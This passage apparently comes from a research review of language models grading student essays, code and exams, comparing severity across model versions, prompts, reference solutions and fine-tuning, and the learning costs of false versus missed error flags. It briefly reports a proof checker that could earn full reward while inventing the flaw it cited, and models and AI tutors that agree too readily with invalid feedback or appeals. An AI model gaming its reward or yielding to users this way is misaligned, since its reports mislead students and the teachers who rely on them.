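Sunkavalli's study also has the most systematic comparison of versions. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, but the other model's provider withdrew it partway through. The prompt contained a fixed rubric for each language and asked only for scores. On the Portuguese essays, the models' marks ranged on average from 30 points above the human marks, for Llama 3.3, to 189 below, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a scale of 1,000. Yet every model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlations alone would have shown little difference between the models.

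The table shows how much higher or lower each newer version marked than the older one, as a percentage of the marking scale. The English figures are the differences between the models' average severities on four sets of essays.

| Older and newer version | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +4.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
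| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1 | −2.0 |

Claude Sonnet's first update made it more generous on the Portuguese essays. Its second made it much harsher on those essays but slightly more generous on the English ones. Nova became more generous in both languages, and Llama became harsher in both. The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that give no details about their markers, so it is uncertain how harsh any model really was, but this does not affect comparisons between versions. The English results are less stable, because the order of the models from harshest to most generous changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the rubric.

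How a teacher uses a model can matter more than the model's version. Kay and colleagues tried four set-ups with both ChatGPT models. The table shows the average difference from the human marks, which averaged 66.1 out of 100.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and rubric | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Essay and rubric, all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| With human marks as a guide | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
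| With human marks and comments as a guide | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

In the first set-up, GPT-4o's small difference could be due to chance, and GPT-5.1 was harsher. In the second, both models were equally generous. Putting all the essays in one chat moved GPT-5.1's average by almost 11 points, more than twice the largest difference between the versions in either of these set-ups. Kay and colleagues do not know why.

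Reviews of research papers showed the opposite result. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 5.5 reviewed the same 24 papers. With one version of the instructions, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 only 21%. Changing the instructions or the software moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two versions ranged from 43 to 79 points. Two Gemini versions had a similar gap. Peer review is a different task from grading, and a lower acceptance rate does not show whether the newer model found more real faults or invented more. But the results do show that an update can change a model's threshold far more than a teacher could correct by changing a sentence in the prompt.

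Updates do not always make models stricter, either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of openly available models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on examples written for the test, but the difference was smaller and less certain on the main set of proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 was more lenient on average than version 3.1, but the larger change was in which proposals scored highest. The update changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%.

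These results agree with those of Lucy and colleagues, who found no shared pattern across successive versions within a family on DrawEduMath. A school that checks an update also needs to allow for chance. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), graders marked the same 23 students' programming notebooks five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same total every time and GPT-5 only 13%, and one student's total varied by 5 points. A change in one student's mark after an update is therefore weak evidence that the grader's tendency has changed, and an average over many students is much more reliable.

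### Whether any family leans one way

The table combines results on student work from this section and earlier ones. "Low" and "high" describe average marks relative to the human marks, and "over-reports" and "overlooks" indicate which error rate is higher.

| Family | Model | Student work | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese and English essays | Low | Sunkavalli |
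| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Psychology essays | High for weak essays, low for strong | OpRaise |
| Claude | Opus 5.5 | Handwritten university work | Overlooks | Vals AI |
| GPT | Version not named | Science answers | Over-reports | Zhao and Li |
| GPT | GPT-4o | Bioscience essays | Near zero or high, depending on set-up | Kay and colleagues |
| GPT | GPT-5.1 Instant | Bioscience essays | Low or high, depending on set-up | Kay and colleagues |
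| Gemini | 2.5-flash-lite | Computer science answers | Near zero | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini | 3 Flash | Psychology essays | High for weak essays, low for strong | OpRaise |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | Computer science answers | Low | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | Class diagrams | Low | *Beyond Grading Accuracy* |
| DeepSeek | Version not named | Science answers | Over-reports | Zhao and Li |
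| Qwen | Qwen-flash | Computer science answers | High | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen | Qwen3-80B | Class diagrams | Low | *Beyond Grading Accuracy* |
| Qwen | Version not named | Science answers | Over-reports | Zhao and Li |
| Gemma | Gemma3-27B | Class diagrams | Near zero, high on the hardest items | *Beyond Grading Accuracy* |
| GLM | GLM 4.7 | Class diagrams | Slightly low | *Beyond Grading Accuracy* |
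| Llama | Llama 2 | English learners' essays | High | Mathew and colleagues |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 | Portuguese essays | High | Sunkavalli |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 | English essays | Low | Sunkavalli |
| Nova | Nova 2 Lite | Portuguese and English essays | Low | Sunkavalli |

DeepSeek comes closest to a consistent tendency, since it was strict on all three tasks. But so were most of the models that marked the class diagrams and all three that marked the science answers, so the strictness may be due as much to the task as to the model family. DeepSeek's rank also varied, since it was the strictest of three models on the computer science answers but the least strict of three on the science answers. Qwen varied even more, as the most generous model on the computer science answers and the strictest on the other two tasks.

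GPT-4o rejected many correct programs in Jin and Chen's experiments, yet it marked bioscience essays as high as or higher than humans did. Claude's results also look contradictory, since it gave essays low marks but overlooked errors in handwritten mathematics. Both of Claude's results could be accurate, because a grader that misses some errors can still give low marks if it deducts too much for the weaknesses it notices.

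Instructions can also shift several families at once. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 28 discrete mathematics exams that people had already marked. A strict prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, while a liberal one gave credit for valid ideas in imperfect form. The liberal prompt reduced every model's average error in exam totals. These averages ranged from 12.5 to 18.4 points with the strict prompt and from 8.0 to 13.8 with the liberal one. This suggests that all six models marked too low with the strict prompt, as Sapkota and Murshed noticed in their first trials. They report only the size of the errors, so it is unclear whether each model marked too high or too low with the liberal prompt. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*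 (2026), Gemma 3 27B marked a computer science exam slightly low with a neutral instruction and high with a lenient one.

The evidence for models from late 2026 is thinner and mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 leaned towards overlooking errors in Vals AI's test, but when reviewing research papers, it rejected most of those its predecessor had accepted.

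## What explains the differences between models

When two models mark differently in separate studies, the cause could be the model, the prompt, the exam or the human markers. For *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia varied many of these one at a time on two programming exams. The computer vision exam was worth 35 points and taken by 570 students, and the machine learning exam was worth about 65 points and taken by 1,038. Two people had independently marked each student's paper, and the researchers used the average of their totals as the gold label.

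The graders were four Gemini models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and 17 open-weight models from six developers, whose parameters anyone can download. Combining these models with different prompts and settings gave 171 configurations on the first exam and 162 on the second.

A configuration's average error is the average distance between its totals and the gold label. The two human graders differed from each other by an average of 2.61 points on the first exam and 5.13 on the second. A model whose average error matches these figures isn't necessarily as good as a human grader, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their individual errors. If human errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, a third human would differ from the average by only about 2.26 points on the first exam. The best configuration, Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt, had an average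 error of 1.64 points.

These are errors in points, so they show shifts in severity and not directly how often a model invented or missed an error.

### The wording of the instructions

The neutral prompt described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict-grader preamble instead described it as "a HARSH teaching assistant" and instructed it to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or different from the rubric. It ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

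On the first exam, this preamble increased the average error of all 17 open-weight models, and the error exceeded 8 points for 14 of them. The researchers treat 8 points as the limit of usable grading, which is about three times the gap between human graders. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave nearly every student zero.

To find out which sentence was responsible, the researchers tested them separately on three models. The table shows average errors out of 35 points.

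| Model | Neutral prompt | "HARSH" only | "HARSH" and minimum score | "HARSH" and no partial credit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The harsh introduction added less than 2 points to the error, while each of the two sentences about withholding credit added much more. Tone made little difference even when those two sentences stayed in. With "FAIR" in place of the harsh adjective, Mistral's average error was still 25.05.

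To apply the ban on partial credit, a model also had to guess whether a task worked, because the prompt included the students' code but not its output, and nobody ran the code. The researchers did not measure how often a model gave zero for code that would have run.

Some of the zeros contradicted the model's own comments. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students zero on the first question, but in 86 of those cases its comment listed credit for parts of the answer. Both human graders had given one of these students the full 12 marks. The model's comment listed part of the student's neural network as not properly frozen, which was probably over-reporting. But the comment still awarded 10 marks, so the mismatch between comment and score caused most of the loss.

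The researchers know which sentences in the prompt caused the grading errors, but not how. One possible explanation is that the ban on partial credit conflicted with the prompt's list of part marks. If so, removing the list should have reduced the error, but it increased it for all five models tested on the first exam, by between 0.15 and 6.42 points. Having the model mark each rubric item separately did not solve the problem either, and Llama gave zero on every item.

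Closed models, which can be used only through their developers' services, also became harsher but stayed within the usable range on the first exam. The table shows their severity in points, with results for a lenient preamble where available.

| Model | First exam: neutral | First exam: strict | First exam: lenient | Second exam: neutral | Second exam: strict | Second exam: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
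| Claude Opus 5 | −3.24 | −5.02 | – | −2.64 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.82 | −2.09 | +0.82 | +1.18 | −1.00 | +3.46 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.78 | −5.44 | +4.01 | +5.98 | −7.83 | +17.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | −4.45 | −6.81 | +1.00 | −1.95 | −3.61 | +7.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.65 | −4.25 | +1.13 | +1.23 | −1.38 | +5.83 |

The strict preamble lowered marks in every case, but it hardly changed how Flash-Lite, the cheapest Gemini model, ranked students. On the first exam, the correlation between Flash-Lite's ranking and the human ranking was 0.84 with the neutral prompt and 0.83 with the strict one. On the second, it was 0.88 with both. This suggests that the preamble changed how many points Flash-Lite deducted more than how well it told strong papers from weak ones.

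A model's severity can change without a change in its threshold for flagging an error, but there is evidence that prompts can move the threshold too. Asking for repairs did this in Jin and Chen's work on computer programs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect when five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct and a faulty version, and the researchers varied the detail in an accompanying account of how an AI assistant had supposedly checked its work. The models rejected more than 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the worst-affected model rose from 58% to 96%.

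In about 60% of the false rejections, the stated reason was that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed this problem and many, but not all, of the false rejections. Labelling mainly affected the three open-weight models, and the two Claude models barely changed. This resembles the contrast between open and closed models on the programming exams, although five models are too few to establish a general difference.

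### Size and family

Model size doesn't clearly explain why the preamble increased error more in some models than in others. If small models follow a harsh instruction too literally because they are less capable, error should have grown less in larger models. Across the 17 open-weight models, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and the growth in error was −0.21, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

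Mistral's error grew the most, to 7.1 times its neutral level, and several models smaller than its 24 billion parameters did better. The error of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 points to 21.02. The only two larger models, with 235 and 480 billion parameters, stayed within the usable range. Both belong to the Qwen family, so this could be due to their size or to something else about how Alibaba built them.

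Larger models were also not consistently more accurate with the neutral prompt. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, the average error on the first exam was 5.68 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.51 for the 14-billion one and 7.49 for the 32-billion one.

Model family doesn't explain much either. All six open-weight families had at least one model that left the usable range, and the eight Qwen models had errors from 3.78 to 24.52 points with the same strict preamble. No Qwen model met the researchers' definition of refusing to grade, which requires zeros for at least 90% of students, but Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gave zeros to 88%, so this barely sets the family apart.

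Neither test isolates the effect of a single factor, because models in different families differ in training data, size and tuning, and even models in one series may differ in more than size. The results do show that neither a model's size nor its developer reliably predicts how harshly it will mark.

### The exam

With the neutral prompt, 13 of the 17 open-weight models marked below the human graders on the first exam, but 15 of the same 17 marked above them on the second. The models' average errors on the two exams were almost uncorrelated. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the largest error on the first exam and one of the smallest on the second.

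Students earned about 74% of the points on the first exam and 46% on the second, counting bonus points. The lower scores alone can make a model look more generous on the second exam, especially if it pulls marks towards the middle of the scale. Llama-3.1-8B, an extreme example, gave an average of about 60% on the first exam and 61% on the second, so it appeared harsh on the first and generous on the second.

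The prompt may also have contributed, because only the first exam had written grading guidelines. When the researchers removed them, all five models tested gave marks 0.4 to 2.5 points higher. The exams also had different markers and rubrics, so the study shows that the exam matters but doesn't isolate why.

Whether the strict preamble helped or hurt also depended on the exam. On the second exam, the preamble brought seven open-weight models closer to the human marks and moved ten further away. Qwen3-Coder-30B's marks went from 10.44 points too high on average to 1.55 points too low, which halved its average error. Among the 16 models that did not refuse to grade, those that had been more generous tended to have smaller increases or larger decreases in error (r = −0.73).

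Some of this correlation is arithmetic. The published signed errors show that the preamble lowered the average marks of all 17 models on the second exam, by between 6 and 40 points. Subtracting 10 points from every paper would make a grader that was 10 points too generous more accurate, but would make an already accurate grader less so.

Average error can also hide a change in severity. On the second exam, the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had an average error of 5.40 points with the neutral prompt and 5.18 with the strict one, and the researchers describe it as indifferent to the preamble. But its severity went from +3.73 to −3.39, so the strict prompt would have lowered a student's grade by about 7 points on average.

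When Flash-Lite reasoned before marking, its average marks rose by 1.6 points on the first exam, where they had been too low, and fell by 10 points on the second, where they had been too high. The average error shrank on both exams, although the marks on the second ended up 4 points too low. A fixed change in severity would have moved both averages in the same direction, so reasoning probably also improved the model's judgement.

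### The reference solution

The researchers also removed the reference solution from the neutral prompt. The table shows how this changed severity.

| Model | First exam: with | First exam: without | Second exam: with | Second exam: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.78 | +3.30 | +5.98 | +12.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (about 100 students) | −0.18 | +0.71 | +3.04 | +3.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −4.84 | +2.16 | +3.77 | +5.57 |
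| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −7.35 | −1.56 | −0.21 | +1.20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.70 | +1.29 | +10.44 | +11.53 |

The researchers conclude that the effects of removing parts of the prompt do not carry over from one exam to the other. This is true of the average error, which fell from 7.49 to 3.12 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the first exam but rose slightly on the second. But the direction of the change in marks did carry over, as all five models marked more generously without the reference solution on both exams.

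A reference solution can make a grader harsher by revealing real errors that the grader would otherwise overlook, as in the tests of typed mathematics by Daheim and colleagues, or by leading the grader to treat any departure from the reference as an error. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B seems to have treated such departures as errors on the first exam. The researchers noticed that its comments often penalised students for using different variable names or ordering layers differently, though they did not count these cases. For Flash-Lite, removing the reference increased the average error on both exams, from 3.34 to 4.13 points and from 7.53 to 12.46, so the extra severity was mostly useful.

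Only the reference solution changed in these comparisons, so they isolate its effect on points. Measuring error rates would also require checking which deductions were justified.

### Training on local marks

If the differences came from limits fixed by a model's size or family, a small amount of extra training should not remove them. The researchers tested this on five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained the models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, each paired with the average of the two graders' marks. For testing, they set aside the answers of another 114 students from the first exam and 208 from the second.

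Before this training, the five models' errors ranged from 4.06 to 7.99 points on the first exam and from 4.66 to 12.30 on the second. Afterwards, they ranged from 1.75 to 2.01 on the first and from 3.29 to 3.53 on the second. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest error on both exams before training and about the same error as the others afterwards.

For a fairer comparison with people, the researchers calculated for each student

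d = ½ (|A − G₁| + |A − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

where A is the model's mark and G₁ and G₂ are the two human marks. A negative average means that the model differs less from the human graders than they differ from each other. With five models and two exams, there were ten such averages. Nine were reliably below zero, and the tenth was too close to zero to tell. This makes the models more consistent with the graders, not necessarily more correct, because any error that both graders habitually overlook is now part of what the models have learned.

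The training also nearly removed the models' sensitivity to harsh wording. Three harsh preambles, including the strict one, raised the trained models' average error by at most 0.32 points, compared with almost 20 for one of the untrained models. A lenient preamble raised most of the trained models' average errors by less than 0.4 points, but it raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's by 1.81 on the second exam.

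Training on local marks therefore corrected severity, but it also seems to have helped the models distinguish strong students from weak ones. Before training, Llama barely did so. Its totals on the first exam had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the human marks. After training, the models' totals had standard deviations between 7.3 and 7.5, and their errors were small. Subtracting a constant from Llama's marks would not have widened their spread.

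Some of what the models learned from one exam carried over to the other. Training on the first exam alone reduced the average error on the second from 7.95 to 5.36 points, and training on the second alone reduced the error on the first from 5.54 to 3.57. Only Gemma-4-E4B did not improve on an exam it had not seen. Both exams came from the same university, so it is not clear how well the training would transfer to a different subject or marking culture.

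### What the models learned earlier

Differences in how developers train models could explain why the models differ before schools adapt them, but these are harder to study because developers rarely publish the details. Lucy and colleagues suspect that training on mostly correct mathematics biases models towards treating work as correct, and they link this training to developers' focus on problem-solving benchmarks. They compare mathematical mistakes to toxic language, which developers want models to recognise but not produce. The training methods used for toxic language might also help models understand mistakes without making more of them.

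The researchers did not test this explanation by training one model on more faulty solutions than another. It also fits a weakness that models share better than it fits the differences between them. All developers have a similar reason to prefer correct mathematics, yet the models in that study erred in both directions.

Another possibility is that training on human preferences makes models too agreeable. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in models that judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At exactly those rates, d′ would be about 1.1 and c about 1.2, so the models were weak at telling valid from invalid feedback and leaned strongly towards accepting it. The study does not isolate the cause of this tendency, and a model may accept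 invalid feedback simply because it cannot find the fault.

The evidence is stronger for the effect of training models to be critical. When Kong and colleagues added mostly invalid proofs to the training data of their proof checker, it rejected more proofs, both valid and invalid, but could tell them apart only about as well as before. This nearly isolates the effect of training data on the threshold for rejecting a proof, although the test had only 94 proofs and the new examples also meant more training. Shao and colleagues showed that the reward matters too, because their checker could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw it reported. However, their results measure the quality of the checker's reports and do not give separate rates for false and missed errors.

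The most controlled training experiment, reported in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the versions their developers later trained as assistants. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, none of which were student work. The later training, called post-training, lowered discrimination (d′) by an average of 0.34. When the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training greatly improved several models that had done poorly. Post-training can therefore improve or worsen discrimination, depending on the task.

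Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Probability theory determines how much more likely a judge should be to answer "AI" when the stated share rises from 20% to 80%. The base models adjusted by only 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six models adjusted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of the increase came from the post-trained models giving more extreme probabilities in general, and its size depended on the wording. A similar overreaction might help explain how one sentence about partial credit could ruin a grader, but testing this would require giving the strict preamble to base models as well.

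To test the effect of training data directly, Laubrock trained five variants of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the same 20,000 conversations. Four of the five were also trained on about 2,000 judgements of news texts, each with a different kind of label. The labels were correct for one variant, followed a stereotype about formal language for another, were random for a third, and answered an unrelated question for the fourth. Correct labels improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook texts. On chat messages, the same training made it rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, because the features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats.

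This experiment isolates the effect of the training examples, since nothing else varied. A grader trained on mistakes from one subject could likewise learn signs of error that mislead it in another, although there was little evidence of this in the two programming exams.

### Changes between versions

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 marked the same students with the same prompts. GPT-5.5 was closer to the human marks in all six combinations of exam and preamble. With the neutral and strict preambles, it was 2.2 to 3.2 points more generous than GPT-5.4. With the lenient preamble, it was about as generous on the first exam and 2.1 points less generous on the second. The difference between the versions depends on the instructions, and the study does not show which change in training produced it.

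A developer may also change a model without changing its name. Such a change, or differences in set-up, could explain why GPT-4o rejected many more correct programs in one of Jin and Chen's studies than in the other. Chen and colleagues queried all their models in a single run to limit the effect of such changes. None of the grading studies described here isolates the effect of an unannounced change.

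Ordinary variation between runs makes such changes hard to detect. With its randomness setting (temperature) at zero, Flash-Lite gave identical marks in five runs for every answer on the first exam, but for only 59.3% of the answers on the second.

Average marks can't show what kind of change an update has made. The table shows four possible outcomes of updating a hypothetical grader. Half the answers contain an error, and the grader deducts 2 points for each error it reports, whether real or invented.

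| Grader | Over-reporting rate | Miss rate | d′ | c | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 20% | 2.12 | 0.22 | +0.10 |
| New version, lower threshold | 20% | 10% | 2.12 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| New version, better discrimination | 5% | 12% | 2.82 | 0.23 | +0.07 |
| New version, deducts an extra half point for each real error | 10% | 20% | 2.12 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

The graders in the second and fourth rows are equally severe, but only the second flags errors more readily. The third grader is much better than the old one, yet it gives almost the same average marks.

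An experiment to tell these cases apart would need matched pairs of answers, one sound and one with a single error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses a similar design with 210 constructed short answers. Each has a checklist of ten elements that are present or absent by design, so the study can report false acceptances, false rejections and leniency separately. A test of graders should include some errors made by real students, since planted ones may be easier to find.

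Both versions would mark every answer during the same period, in random order and with the same prompt. Each would give its usual verdict and mark, and rate from 1 to 6 how likely the answer is to contain an error. The tester would repeat the procedure several times to measure ordinary variation.

Settings such as temperature also have to stay the same across versions. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small models answer factual questions at seven temperatures and used the probability of each answer as a measure of confidence. Higher temperatures changed both the threshold and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A tester who compares versions at different temperatures could therefore mistake the effect of the setting for a change in the model. Some services, including the one for Claude Opus 5, do not let users set the temperature, so a tester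 would have to use the default and rely on repeated runs.

The ratings would give an ROC curve for each version. If the area under the curve is the same but the usual verdicts fall at a different point on it, the threshold has moved. If the area has changed, discrimination has changed. The bell curves for sound and faulty work may have different spreads, as the curves for wrong and right answers did in all 42 of Cacioli's conditions. In that case, a better measure than d′ is

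dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(1 − M) − s z(F)]

where s is the slope of the ROC curve after converting both axes to z values. With a slope of 1, dₐ equals d′.

The tester should also run both versions with a neutral and a strict preamble. If the strict preamble mainly moves the threshold, c, the measurement is working as intended. In Laubrock's study, changing the stated share of AI texts moved c much more than d′, but d′ still changed by an average of 0.14, so a d′ difference of that size between versions would not be convincing.

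With 300 sound and 300 faulty answers and error rates like those of the old version in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two versions would be about ±0.36 for d′ and ±0.18 for c. These intervals are narrow enough to detect the changes in the second and third rows. Halving them would take four times as many answers.

Another approach is to plant errors of increasing seriousness and plot how often each version flags them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses such a curve to study when models decide to act. A steeper curve means better discrimination, and the point where the model switches from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" is its threshold.

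Either experiment would show what changed between two versions, but not why. To find the cause, researchers would need models saved after each stage of training, or would have to train the variants themselves. They could adapt Laubrock's design by giving several copies of one base model the same general training and 2,000 marked student answers each. The answers would be mostly sound for one copy, mostly faulty for another, evenly mixed for a third and randomly labelled for a fourth. If the copy trained on mostly faulty answers flagged more of both the sound and the faulty work than the others, but had the same area under its ROC curve, the mix of training examples would have changed its threshold for flagging errors but not its ability to tell sound work from faulty work.

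## What each kind of mistake costs and how to limit it

A grading mistake on an exam mainly affects the student's marks, but on homework its effect on learning may matter more. Li and colleagues tested how each kind of mistake affected students' next attempt at a similar problem.

### Effects on learning

Their results come from 65 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois, 36 of whom took an online survey and 29 an interview. Each problem showed a few lines of Python code, and the student had to explain in plain English what the code did. The grader was a simple statistical model based on words and pairs of words. It was about 87% accurate, similar to the course's teaching assistants. After each answer, students saw whether it had been marked right or wrong, along with some sample answers.

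The students did six practice problems in the survey or eight in the interview. To produce enough grading mistakes, the researchers had the system mark two problems right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. Students then answered an altered version of every problem without feedback. For example, a "less than" sign might become a "greater than" sign.

The researchers couldn't randomly choose which students would write a wrong answer, so they used a statistical model to adjust for differences between students, between questions and in students' confidence. The table gives the model's estimates of how often students got the altered problem right.

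| First answer | Grader's verdict | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong (correct flag) | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong | Right (overlooking) | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right | Right (correct pass) | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right | Wrong (over-reporting) | 36.3% | 61.7% |

Overlooking errors hurt students' later performance in both the survey and the interviews. Over-reporting clearly hurt it only in the survey, since the small drop in the interviews could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspect that over-reporting did less harm in the interviews because students explained their reasoning to an interviewer, but they did not test this.

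They conclude that overlooking does more harm and that a grader used for practice should prioritize avoiding it. The survey percentages alone do not support this, because over-reporting led to a drop of 31 percentage points and overlooking to a drop of 21, although the first figure rests on only 19 cases. The students' written answers are better evidence. After over-reporting, 22 of their 23 wrong answers to altered problems still showed a correct understanding of the code. Most of these students had reworded a good answer until it was too vague. After overlooking, about 60% of the wrong answers repeated the original mistake or added new ones.

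Over-reporting can teach students something false. After a grader marked a correct answer wrong, one student decided that there was no need to mention which list the code used. The course required that detail, and the student later got an altered version of the problem wrong for leaving out a similar one.

There is less evidence for language models. IZA's *Can AI match human educators* describes a trial in which neither students nor instructors knew where feedback came from. Students who received GPT-3.5 feedback did worse on later assessments, while those who received GPT-4 feedback did as well as those who received human feedback. The trial does not separate the effects of over-reporting and overlooking.

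In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied an earlier step, whether students act on faulty feedback at all. American eighth-graders wrote essays about the physics of a roller coaster, and a program checked each essay for six ideas. It showed a green tick for each idea it found and an orange question mark for each one it didn't. The students then revised their essays.

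In a sample of 60 students, the program ticked 67 ideas that were missing and queried 24 that were present. If a missing idea is treated as an error, the published figures give a miss rate of about 45% and an over-reporting rate of about 11%. Students revised the idea in 22 of the 24 over-reported cases, but in only 15 of the 67 overlooked ones.

The counts also imply that students acted on about 58 of the 81 correct queries, or 72%. They followed false queries at least as readily as correct ones, which suggests that few checked the queries against their essays. Another reason may be that an idea already on the page is easier to revise than one the student has never had. Among the 34 students with complete data, those who left more overlooked gaps unfilled scored slightly lower on a later physics test, but the difference could be due to chance.

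### Which mistakes students notice

In the survey by Li and colleagues, students reported 10 of 19 false flags but only 2 of 52 overlooked errors. Nearly half the students said afterwards that they had not reported every mistake they noticed. Excluding those students, the researchers estimate that students noticed about 20% of overlooked errors. Interviewees recognised 29 of 37 false flags and 16 of 50 overlooked errors.

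One reason is that students in the survey spent about a third less time on feedback when the grader passed a wrong answer than when it flagged one. But even students who spent the same time were less likely to admit a mistake once the grader had marked them right. Some read the sample answers and decided that their wrong answer was "similar". The students also believed that the grader rejected about a third of right answers and passed only about a tenth of wrong ones, so they had little reason to question a pass.

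A school that learns about mistakes only from complaints will hear mostly about over-reporting. In the Illinois course, the instructors set out to reduce rejections of right answers because students' unhappiness about those was easier to see.

*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes a system that depends on such complaints. Students at Offenburg University in Germany solved problems on paper and entered each result as a capital letter in a table. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the letters from 61 exams, which contained roughly 2,400 right answers and 750 wrong ones. It read each exam twice, once with only the page and once with the correct letters as a hint.

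| Input | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Exams graded too low | Exams graded too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page only | 52 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Page and correct letters | 14 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

The hint reduced over-reporting but made the model more likely to misread a student's wrong letter as the correct one. This side effect was severe with xAI's Grok-4.3, where over-reports fell from 239 to 39 but overlooked errors rose from 1 to 193, about a quarter of all wrong answers.

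Grabowski prefers the version with the hint. No students reviewed their results in the study, so Grabowski's statement that student review caught all three exams graded too low is a prediction that these cases "would surface as complaints". The prediction is plausible for this format, because a student only has to compare letters, but contesting a deduction in a long proof or an essay takes more knowledge and confidence. The proposed system also asks students to reply only if their grade should be higher, so it would not correct the four grades that were too high.

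Appeals can also lead to more overlooked errors. Li and colleagues mention an earlier course with a similar grader in which students often appealed correct flags. If the person or model deciding the appeal gives in too easily, as the AI tutors did in Kasneci and Kasneci's dialogues, they will pass some errors that the grader had caught.

### Whether a teacher's check is enough

Teachers could in principle catch both kinds of mistake. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou says the usual reassurance about AI decisions is "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this reassurance on 1,339 teachers in Greece.

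Each teacher saw one student exercise with five parts and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a version with four parts right and a fair mark of 8, and the others saw a version with one part right and a fair mark of 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far, on average, these were from the fair mark.

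| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 instead of 8 (too low) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 instead of 2 (too high) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The raw difference was 0.20 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, it was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the mark was too high, the label made no reliable difference.

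Much of the error remained in every group, and this matters more than the label. The suggested mark was 3 points off, and the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off, even though a checklist told them which parts were right and they did not have to find any errors themselves. Under both labels, the remaining gap was larger when the suggested mark was too high. This does not prove that teachers failed to notice the problem, since some may have seen it and been unwilling to give a student 2 out of 10, but the student would have kept undeserved points in either case.

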